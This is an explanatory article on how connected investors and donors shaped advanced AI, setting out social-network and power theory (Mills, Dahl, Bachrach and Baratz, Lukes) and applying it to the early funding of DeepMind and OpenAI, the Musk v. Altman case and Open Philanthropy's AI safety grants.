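# Elite social networks and agenda-setting power over advanced AI

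## Social networks, agenda-setting and how influence is shown

A fairly small set of investors, donors, founders and board members has had a large part in deciding which risks from artificial intelligence (AI) get attention, which laboratories get money and which rules governments consider. Many of these people had already worked together, invested together or funded one another. These connections are easy to document, but it is harder to establish whether they changed the decisions. Social scientists argued over the same problem in studying American cities and corporations long before anyone raised it about AI, and their argument produced a vocabulary for describing connections and a fairly demanding standard of proof.

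### Ties and positions

A *tie* is a documented link between two people or organisations through co-founding a company, investment, a grant, service on the same board, employment or marriage. Unrecorded friendships may matter more, but outsiders cannot check them. People with many ties to one another and fewer to outsiders form a *circle*. A *broker* is a person or organisation that connects groups that would otherwise have little contact.

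An *interlock* exists when one person or investment firm sits on the boards of two organisations. Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who killed the inner circle?*, describe the interlocks among large American companies as largely accidental, since a board that recruits a director also gains a link to the director's other company. These links still have consequences, because directors use what they learn on one board when they make decisions on another.

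Network analysts quantify a person's position with measures of *centrality*. The simplest is *degree*, the number of ties a person has. *Betweenness* measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. In an invented example, four investors put money into three firms, and any two who share a firm count as tied.

| Investor | Firms backed | Tied to | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
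| A | X, Y | B, C | 2 | 0 |
| B | X, Y | A, C | 2 | 0 |
| C | Y, Z | A, B, D | 3 | 0.67 |
| D | Z | C | 1 | 0 |

Four investors make six possible pairs. Four of those pairs share a firm (A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D), so the *density* of the network, meaning the share of possible ties that exist, is 4/6, or 0.67. C's betweenness is the share of the three pairs excluding C whose shortest path runs through C. A and B are tied directly, but the shortest paths from A to D and from B to D both run through C, so C's betweenness is 2/3, or 0.67. It equals the density only by coincidence, because density describes the whole network, not just C. C is the broker in this network, since D would have no ties if C had never backed Z.

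C and D are tied because they own shares in the same firm, but they may never have spoken. Firm Y alone accounts for three of the four ties, because every pair of its investors counts as a tie. A single funding round with ten investors creates 45 ties. A dense map of co-investors can therefore mean that the same people repeatedly choose to invest together, or just that a few rounds were large. The same ambiguity affects measurements of how concentrated the AI industry's network is.

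If two investors back the same firms, one may be copying the other, or they may never have discussed an investment and simply like the same sort of company. Similar people tend to form ties with one another, which sociologists call *homophily*, so even an accurate map of ties cannot show who influenced whom.

### Positions against decisions

The classic argument for inferring power from the positions people hold is *The Power Elite* (1956), by the American sociologist C. Wright Mills. Mills argued that the people at the top of the big corporations, the federal executive and the military formed overlapping circles that made the decisions of national consequence. He gave more weight to the posts they held than to their individual decisions, and wrote that their failure to act is often of greater consequence than the decisions they do make (quoted in *Power elites after fifty years*, a 2009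 post on the social-science blog Understanding Society).

The political scientist Robert Dahl's *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) grants that the belief that "they" run things is simple and compelling, but finds it suspiciously convenient because a believer can always put it in a form that nobody can disprove. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule it, the believer can say that hidden leaders do, and if those turn out not to rule either, that there are others behind them.

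Dahl wanted the claim that an elite rules to be falsifiable. His test, as Steven Lukes sets it out in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), was to find key political decisions on which the supposed elite wanted something different from every other likely group, and see whether the elite regularly got its way. Dahl called it astounding that neither Mills nor Floyd Hunter, who had studied the leaders of Atlanta, had seriously tried to examine a range of specific cases.

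G. William Domhoff, a sociologist in Mills's tradition, regards this as a manoeuvre. On the website *Who Rules America?*, Domhoff argues that Dahl turned a question about who governs America into one about method, for which Dahl could then set the rules. Domhoff also points out that Mills saw positions as only one part of the problem and did not think anyone could infer policy directly from the careers of policy-makers. The complaint has some merit as history, but it also means the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither believes that a list of who held which positions is enough to show influence.

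Dahl applied the stricter method in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. He examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each one, he recorded who had initiated the winning proposal, who had vetoed someone else's and who had proposed something that was defeated, then added up the successes and defeats. According to David Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the most influential people differed from one issue area to the next, which Dahl's side took as evidence that power in the city was dispersed.

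Counting how often people get what they ask for can overstate their influence. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz imagine a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority already finds acceptable. Every bill passes, but the president has shown no power over Congress. Similarly, a donor who asks a government only for what officials were already about to do would get every request without having influenced them.

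### Control of the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz's larger objection was that Dahl had begun his analysis too late in the process. By the time a council votes, somebody or something has already settled what it will vote on. Their article *Two Faces of Power* (1962) described a second face of power, which is keeping issues from coming up. This is the core of *agenda-setting*, which is influence over which problems and options people consider at all, rather than over the final choice. People who can keep an item off the agenda can often put one on it too.

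They used the term *nondecision* for a choice that suppresses a challenge before it reaches the people who could act on it. Lukes summarises examples from their research in Baltimore, where the mayor and business leaders kept the demands of Black residents from becoming threatening political issues by making certain appointments and setting up task forces.

Sceptics asked how anyone could study things that do not happen. Nelson Polsby, a defender of Dahl's approach, wrote that every event has an infinity of alternatives, and that an observer who picks out the "suppressed" ones is likely to choose those they favour. The only answer he found satisfactory was to study outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted but did not get. A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), argued that the concept of nondecisions lumps together covert control by particular people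 and the general bias of a political system. The distinction matters for claims about connected individuals, because if a proposal for strict licensing of AI companies never reaches a minister, a well-placed adviser may have stopped it, or the ministry may never take up such proposals from anyone.

Bachrach and Baratz looked for grievances, overt or covert, that the system had shut out. Lukes went further, arguing that the most effective use of power is to prevent grievances from forming, by shaping what people want and can imagine. *Framing* is a related but milder kind of influence. It means presenting an issue so that some causes and remedies seem natural and others do not. Someone who comes to see AI mainly as a race between countries will think of different laws from someone who comes to see it mainly as a hazardous product, and both may feel they reached their view on their own.

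The danger is a return to the theory that nobody can disprove. Lukes guarded against this by insisting that any claim of power, including Dahl's, implies a counterfactual, which is that B would have thought or acted differently without A. When there is open conflict, the counterfactual is easy to establish because B has said what B wanted. Without it, the researcher has to find other grounds for the counterfactual and also identify how A made the difference.

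Lukes's model was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution. In the 1940s, the neighbouring Indiana cities of Gary and East Chicago had similar populations and were about equally polluted. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a clean-air ordinance in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly intervened. Its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing, and its reputation was enough to keep people from raising the issue. His interviews with leaders in 51 cities also showed that the issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power.

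It is good work, and the comparison between the cities is its most persuasive part, but it has a gap. Lukes infers that Gary's residents would have chosen clean air because people would rather not be poisoned, assuming each time that clean air would not mean losing their jobs. Baldwin replies that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker may have weighed wages against smoke and kept quiet, uninfluenced by US Steel's power over opinion.

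Baldwin is also right that the textbook contrast treats Dahl unfairly. Dahl discussed agenda control in print in 1953 and once calculated that one could distinguish some 14,000 types of influence. The quarrel was mostly over what to measure. Lukes later withdrew his original claim that power always works against the interests of the person subject to it. On his revised view, a funder can have power over a laboratory and still benefit it. *Lukes on power* (Understanding Society, 2010) raises a more practical objection, that Lukes says little about the social mechanisms that let one group prevail over another. Social ties may be one such mechanism, so researchers need to study networks and power together.

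Some of the literature on AI takes a view close to Lukes's. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that the industry's financiers and developers profit when critics spend their energy on what AI really is or whether a given model is biased. They call such topics decoys that distract from the network of money and relationships behind the technology, and they want critics to target that network instead of individual companies. The advice to look at relationships is sound. But the claim that even hostile criticism strengthens the network has the problem Dahl raised, because it is hard to say what observation would count against it.

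Their account of markets is easier to test. They write that dominant firms can secure their position by pushing governments to drop regulations, pay subsidies or write rules too expensive for newcomers to meet. Such pressure can lead to *regulatory capture*, in which policy serves the regulated industry instead of the public interest. Showing capture requires evidence both that a rule serves the industry and that it fails the public. A costly safety test may suit the largest AI companies because their smaller rivals cannot afford it, but it may also prevent accidents. Evidence that the industry likes a rule, or helped to draft it, is therefore not enough to show capture.

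### When an elite comes apart

Mills and Dahl both wrote as though an elite, if there was one, would know what it wanted and stick together. In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), Mark Mizruchi argues that the heads of the largest American companies were fairly united and politically moderate after the Second World War, but grew divided because their victories over labour and regulation in the 1970s and 1980s left them with less need of one another. In his example, rising health care costs were reducing company profits, yet chief executives, despite the advantages of their position, could not unite behind reform in 1993 or again under President Obama, as Bookforum's review *Born to Run Things* recounts.

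Data on board interlocks, where two companies share a director, support the same conclusion. The average large American company had about seven interlocks in 2000 and about five in 2010. Over the same period, the number of companies with more than 20 fell from 62 to one. Chu and Davis suspect that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, and other governance reforms discouraged directors from serving on several boards at once. They conclude that there is no longer a far-reaching inner circle for an ambitious director to join.

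Domhoff disagrees. In comparing the two positions, he reviews taxes, health care and trade between 1990 and 2010 and argues that corporate dominance continued. The dispute is ongoing, and Mizruchi titled his reply to a more recent critic *Fractured? Yes. Reconfigured? Maybe. Unified? Unlikely*. An LSE blog post about Chu and Davis's research raises the possibility that the connections moved to private equity, charity boards or social clubs, but reports no sign that a replacement had yet taken shape.

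Whether a circle of people around AI is united needs to be checked in each case. Very close ties risk groupthink, in which members fail to examine alternatives because they value agreement. But rich and well-connected people can also want opposite things, and their spending can cancel out.

### Four questions for any case

The same questions apply whether the supposed influence is an early investment in a laboratory or a clause in a bill.

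1. Was there a tie?
2. Did it give access or money?
3. Did an agenda, a laboratory's funding or a governance option change?
4. Would it have changed anyway?

Company filings, grant records and lists of directors usually answer the first question. The second is whether anyone used the tie to get a meeting, a job or money; C and D in the invented network might never have done so. Answering the third requires a dated event, such as the addition of a topic to a summit programme or the removal of an option from a draft law. Defeats matter as much as victories here. Lukes faulted Dahl for concluding that any dissatisfied group could get a hearing in New Haven after studying only groups that had succeeded. Anyone who studies only the victories of connected people will make the same mistake and conclude that they always win.

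Most claims of influence fail on the fourth question. Lukes describes one problem, overdetermination. Suppose that firm X needs a single backer to survive, that A and B would each have paid the whole sum, and that both put money in. Each did enough to save the firm, but it would have survived if one of them had stayed out. The best evidence is a comparison like Crenson's, with a similar place or company that lacked the tie. Failing that, one can look for other funders who were ready to invest, or for plans written before the connected person arrived. The answer will often be only probable.

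Existing agreement can also be mistaken for influence. Bachrach and Baratz describe an armed sentry who shouts at an approaching man in uniform to halt or be shot. The man halts because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. He would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed, so the sentry only appears to have exercised power. Homophily produces the same illusion on a larger scale. In a hypothetical group of 100 officials, 40 already favour a certain AI rule. A donor who also favours it gets to know 30 of those 40, because they attend the same conferences, and only 10 of the other 60. Three-quarters of the donor's acquaintances then vote for the rule, compared with one in six of the officials the donor has never met, even though the donor changed nobody's vote.

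Telling the two apart requires knowing what people believed before they met. It also helps to look at what people did when they held the belief without the tie, or had the tie without the belief. Even where the belief came first, the money can still matter. A grant to a researcher who has worried about dangerous AI for ten years may well affect how many colleagues the researcher can hire and who in government hears the argument, even though it doesn't change the researcher's mind. A donor who chooses which of many sincere believers to fund has some power over the agenda without having persuaded anyone.

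## The investors who funded DeepMind and OpenAI, 2010 to 2018

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, both got their early money from people who knew one another and worried, to varying degrees, about what advanced AI might do. Several had grown rich at the online payments firm PayPal. Peter Thiel and Elon Musk each co-founded one of the two start-ups that merged in 2000 to form it, and Reid Hoffman, who later co-founded LinkedIn, was an executive there. Thiel and Musk both invested in DeepMind, and all three were among OpenAI's announced backers.

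### From the Singularity Summit to DeepMind

Thiel reached DeepMind through a small charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then came to believe that machines far more intelligent than humans could endanger people, and by 2005 the institute had turned to that problem, which most AI scientists ignored. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

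MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among the institute's major supporters, but the size of the gifts is less certain. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a page on a longevity enthusiasts' website, puts them at more than $1.6 million and mentions matching funds of $100,000 in 2006 and $200,000 in 2007. If that is about right, Thiel gave roughly as much as Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,631,447 in direct gifts from Tallinn. Thiel also helped fund the Singularity Summit, an annual conference the institute ran from 2006.

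In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and his colleagues Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. According to *Book Review*, a Substack essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes how Hassabis made the pitch at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to invest £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time, which made Thiel DeepMind's first major investor.

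Yudkowsky was the broker between three little-known founders in Britain and Thiel, a rich investor in California. But Hassabis told the Times that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and had planned to use Thiel's love of chess to get his interest. Someone that determined might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky. The institute probably made the approach quicker, and it had already accustomed Thiel to an idea that most investors would have found eccentric.

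About two years later, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, which had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Hassabis got a tour of SpaceX's headquarters. Over lunch, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had not thought of that, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. If the story is accurate, it is a rare case in which the order of events is clear. Musk began to worry about the machines after he met Hassabis, so the founder influenced the investor, which is the opposite of what people usually suspect.

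### Shareholders and the sale to Google

When DeepMind was sold, Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, owned 4,490,487 of its 16,406,358 shares, or about 27 per cent, while Hassabis owned 21 per cent, Suleyman 5 and Legg 4. These figures come from Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, which took them from the British company register. Tallinn's part was much smaller than many accounts suggest. According to a correction beneath the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently by Tallinn himself, his fund missed the first round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent.

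By late 2012 Thiel, the largest outside shareholder, had stopped investing in DeepMind because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's biography. The reviewer rightly finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description of AGI in 2012. Hassabis had always told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But he disliked fundraising, and large companies had begun to spend heavily on AI researchers.

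Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. The founders required that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI the company built. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but refused these conditions, while Google accepted them and paid $650 million. The founders gave up money for safety terms, which is good evidence that they meant what they said about risk. It is weaker evidence that their investors influenced them, since the founders had links to Yudkowsky's community before Thiel invested.

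Musk made a profit when Google bought DeepMind, but he no longer had a stake in the company. DeepMind's new ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX, with Musk and Google's Larry Page present. By then Musk had agreed to a plan for a rival laboratory.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In early 2015 the people worried about AI still seemed to be on fairly good terms with the people building it. That January the Future of Life Institute, a charity co-founded the year before by Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others, held a private conference in Puerto Rico. Musk, Hassabis and leading academic researchers attended. Afterwards the institute published an open letter urging scientists to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. Musk, the DeepMind founders, Stephen Hawking and eventually thousands of others signed it.

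The letter called for research and proposed no limits on what anyone could build. The attached list of research priorities ranged from employment and law to the control of systems more intelligent than people, so a computer scientist who thought talk of extinction absurd could still sign.

Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million. In July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. The case for influence is fairly strong here, because a social tie led to money, and a research agenda with almost no dedicated funding acquired some within six months. The number of applications shows that many researchers were willing to work on such questions, so Musk probably did not change many minds. But there had been little funding for this research before 2015, and few other donors were offering sums of that size.

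### The plan for a laboratory outside Google

The cooperative spirit of the Puerto Rico conference did not last the year. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The lawsuit between the two men later made the exchange public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with other correspondence from OpenAI's founding.

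The idea for OpenAI came before the quarrel between Musk and his friend Page that popular accounts treat as the company's origin. Altman made his proposal in May 2015, and by 24 June Musk had answered "Agree on all" to a detailed plan. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party that July, when Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The quarrel may have hardened Musk's resolve before the dinner that led to OpenAI, which took place a few weeks later.

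That plan, meant to keep AI out of the hands of one company, would have given control to five men who had become rich from technology: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. By November Altman had replaced this plan with a smaller board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. The draft bylaws would have required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

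In the June email, Altman also suggested delaying a letter on regulation that he and Musk had been discussing. He could release it once the laboratory was under way, with a message about the constraints the world needed, and he offered to leave Musk's name off. Although Altman promised to support regulation and expected the delay to attract more signatories, the two men settled in private that they would start the laboratory before arguing publicly for constraints.

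The founders told the public that they wanted to spread the benefits of AI widely. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name the court record redacts warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." Two months later OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for Wired's fact-checker saying that giving away research might not be the best approach in the longer term, though the part about recruitment stayed private. Given that draft, critics go a bit far when they treat the emails as proof of deception.

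### One billion dollars announced

Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk told them that this would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He wrote that they should announce $1 billion and that he would cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI announced that figure on 11 December, naming Musk, Altman, Brockman, Thiel and Hoffman among its backers, but it received much less.

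| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Brockman and Altman's original target | $100 million |
| Commitment announced in December 2015 | $1 billion |
| Given by Musk, by OpenAI's 2024 account | under $45 million |
| Given by Musk, as reported at the 2026 trial | about $38 million |
| Given by all other donors, by OpenAI's account | over $90 million |

The two donor totals come from OpenAI's post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), and the $38 million figure comes from Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By these figures, the nonprofit received about $130 million, or 13 per cent of the announced sum, and Musk gave no more than a third of what it received. The other donors included the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, which granted $30 million in 2017.

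The launch announcement had warned that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in its first few years, so it would be unfair to treat the rest as simply a broken promise. The pledge could also help with recruiting even if the money was never collected. The founders were competing for perhaps a few dozen researchers, and a billion dollars in backing gave those researchers reason to believe the laboratory would still exist in five years. Musk wrote to Altman that the whole point of the launch was to attract top talent, and he offered to telephone anyone who seemed uncertain.

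### Control, Google and Musk's exit

The founders repeatedly expressed fear of Google in their correspondence. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A decade later he similarly testified in court that Google had the money, the computers and the talent, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

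The fear of concentrated power soon applied to the founders themselves. By mid-2017 they had concluded that AGI would need far more computing power than a charity could buy. Sutskever estimated that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, and that one of Google's AI teams had around 100,000. Everyone, including Musk, accepted that they needed some kind of for-profit company, and they spent six weeks negotiating over who would run it.

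*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces much of that argument. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email on 20 September. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one. They argued that it therefore made no sense to design a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

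Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay with the nonprofit. Hoffman covered the salaries. In early 2018 Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and in February he left. That December he wrote in an email that OpenAI had zero chance of mattering next to Google and that humanity's future was now in the hands of "Demis". OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email, but Tech Emails, an online index of the trial exhibits, includes it.

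OpenAI was a defendant when it released most of this, and it chose what to release. In its heading, OpenAI accuses Musk of demanding "absolute control", but in the same email Musk predicted that his initial control would "change quickly" and described a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman did not believe he would give up control. They may have been right, but nobody tested it. In their email, they also admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they were afraid of harming the relationship, and because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions.

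### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, when he already owned a competing laboratory, xAI. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had funded into a business that enriched them. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit company and that his donations came without conditions. Altman testified that the co-founders thought no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

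On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust by investing in OpenAI. The time limits were three years for such a breach and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. The jury evidently believed Musk had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than that.

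The verdict form shows that the jurors considered only the deadlines for Musk's claims, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken one, or whether anyone had profited unlawfully. The verdict does not prove that OpenAI stayed true to its mission or that Musk's story was false. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. A week later, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his antitrust claims may also go to a second phase in the trial court.

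### Whether the money would have come anyway

Both laboratories undoubtedly got money through these ties, but it is harder to say what would have happened without these particular investors.

How much DeepMind needed Thiel depends on the year. In 2010 few people were interested in AI, let alone AGI, and Thiel liked the company partly because the bet was so contrarian. Hassabis might have found another backer, but there is no obvious candidate, and the delay could have been long. By the end of 2012 there were several possible backers. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students had just shown how well neural networks could recognise objects in photographs, and they auctioned themselves without any worried donor arranging it. Google won at $44 million after bids from Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and, briefly, DeepMind itself. DeepMind also had ordinary backers,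 such as the venture capital firm Horizons Ventures, which is listed in DeepMind's entry on LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people. Thiel's first cheque probably decided whether DeepMind existed in 2011, but it had much less effect on whether a large technology company would be pursuing advanced AI by 2014.

Musk's money was probably easier for OpenAI to replace than his reputation. Other donors gave at least twice as much as Musk, and Hoffman stepped in when Musk stopped paying. In January 2018 Brockman reported a "very large appetite for investments" among the people he had talked to, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. But Altman wanted Musk involved even if Musk had no time to spare, because his public support would help with recruiting.

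The replacements also came through personal ties. Hoffman was on OpenAI's board and had sold LinkedIn to Microsoft. Altman already knew Microsoft's chief technology officer, and he ran into its chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a conference in Sun Valley. OpenAI would plausibly have survived the loss of any one backer, but there is much less evidence that it would have survived without the circle as a whole.

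### Whether worry about AI sped up the race

Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman meant this as something close to a compliment. Yudkowsky, who would rather nobody built AGI, has blamed OpenAI's launch for destroying an emerging spirit of cooperation and badly damaging humanity's chances of survival. Metz and colleagues find it paradoxical that the people who say they fear AI most have been so eager to build it.

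The founders answer that they could not prevent AGI and could only affect who built it and how carefully. Altman made that argument in an email in May 2015. Suleyman made a version of it for DeepMind, telling the Times that he saw no contradiction because the goal was to mitigate the downsides of a technology with huge benefits.

The founders' justification depends on the claim that AGI was coming anyway. They had a motive to believe this, since it let them do what they already wanted to do, but the Toronto results and the auction are good evidence that a boom would have happened without Thiel, Musk or Yudkowsky. Still, more entrants can speed up even an inevitable race, and the founders bid against each other for researchers despite fearing one. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised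 every founding salary by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers. Two months later Musk told Brockman to go higher still, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

Facebook and Google were already paying more than OpenAI, so it would be wrong to blame OpenAI for AI researchers' high pay. The most defensible conclusion is that people worried about AI brought DeepMind forward, perhaps by years, and gave Google a serious rival sooner. Nobody can say with confidence how much this changed the timing of powerful AI. The acceleration might have been justified if OpenAI had made the field more careful, as its founders intended. Their emails are not encouraging on that point, since they contain far more about hiring and control than about methods for making AI safe.

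The financier Jeffrey Epstein also gave money to AI researchers. In January 2020 the law firm Goodwin Procter, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had hired to investigate, reported that Epstein had given the university $850,000 between 2002 and 2017, mostly after his 2008 conviction for soliciting prostitution from a minor. The first gift, of $100,000, supported Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and $525,000 went to the MIT Media Lab. These gifts are as well documented as Thiel's to the Singularity Institute, and their amounts are better documented. But none is known to have led to anything like the introduction to Hassabis. No frontier lab is known to have started through them, and no one has traced any AI policy to them. Epstein's money bought him the company of scientists and some respectability, which is a scandal for the institutions that accepted it, but it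 is not evidence that he influenced the course of AI.

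## The donors who funded AI safety research and Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the largest donors to research on the dangers of AI. Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook, and Altman had wanted him to be one of the five men governing OpenAI's technology. In 2011 the couple started a foundation, Good Ventures, which partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership. Its staff investigated causes and recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid for almost all of them. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, because by then it was also advising other donors and wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures.

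Coefficient Giving's founders and many of its early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. They began funding work on AI in 2015, when most philanthropists would have found the subject strange. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Smith that they had seen "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

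### The foundation's share of the field

The giving has grown fast. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The foundation's share of AI safety funding ranges from about 22 to 72 per cent, depending on the year and on what people count as part of the field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* shows that in 2023 the foundation gave more than half the money among specialist funds. Its share falls to about a third when the total also includes academic and smaller sources and the post's estimate of what AI companies spent on their own safety teams. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives rough figures for the main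 donors in 2025 and 2026.

| Year | The foundation's giving | Total used for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | Three specialist funds, $80 million | 57% |
| 2023 | $46 million | The same funds plus companies, academia and smaller sources, $145 million | 32% |
| 2025 | $400 million | Donors in the bulletin, $554 million | 72% |
| 2026 (expected) | $1 billion | Donors in the bulletin, $1.78 billion | 56% |

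The bulletin's $400 million includes more kinds of grant than Coefficient's $351 million, but the share is still about 70 per cent using the smaller figure. Some money is also counted twice because the large funds give to the small ones.

Company spending should be counted when measuring how much safety work gets done, but not when measuring the grant money open to independent researchers. The foundation has provided well over half of that grant money. Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (2024) also put Good Ventures above 50 per cent of philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much lower figure. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies a field of $450 million to $750 million and a share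 of 22 to 37 per cent. But Coefficient Giving used this rough multiple to show how small the field was, and it is a poor basis for calculating any funder's share.

The gap between the largest and second-largest donors has also widened. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about two-thirds as much as Open Philanthropy in 2023, but only about a tenth as much in 2025.

### A grant to OpenAI and a seat on its board

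OpenAI first approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with a larger proposal. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI's general use. By OpenAI's later account, this was more than a fifth of all the donations the nonprofit received. Karnofsky, then the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work.

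Open Philanthropy (2017) was frank about wanting influence, writing that the case for its grant to OpenAI "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The foundation's staff reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

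The announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had consulted its technical advisers before deciding, but it did not say whether these two had recused themselves. The disclosure let outsiders give the decision less weight because of these ties, but it did not make the decision more independent.

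It is much less clear what the board seat changed. OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had probably converged on how broadly to distribute AI before Karnofsky joined the board, which is evidence against the seat having influenced OpenAI on that subject. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on broad distribution, but by the time of the grant it knew of no clear disagreement left. Sutskever had written more than a year before the grant that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer.

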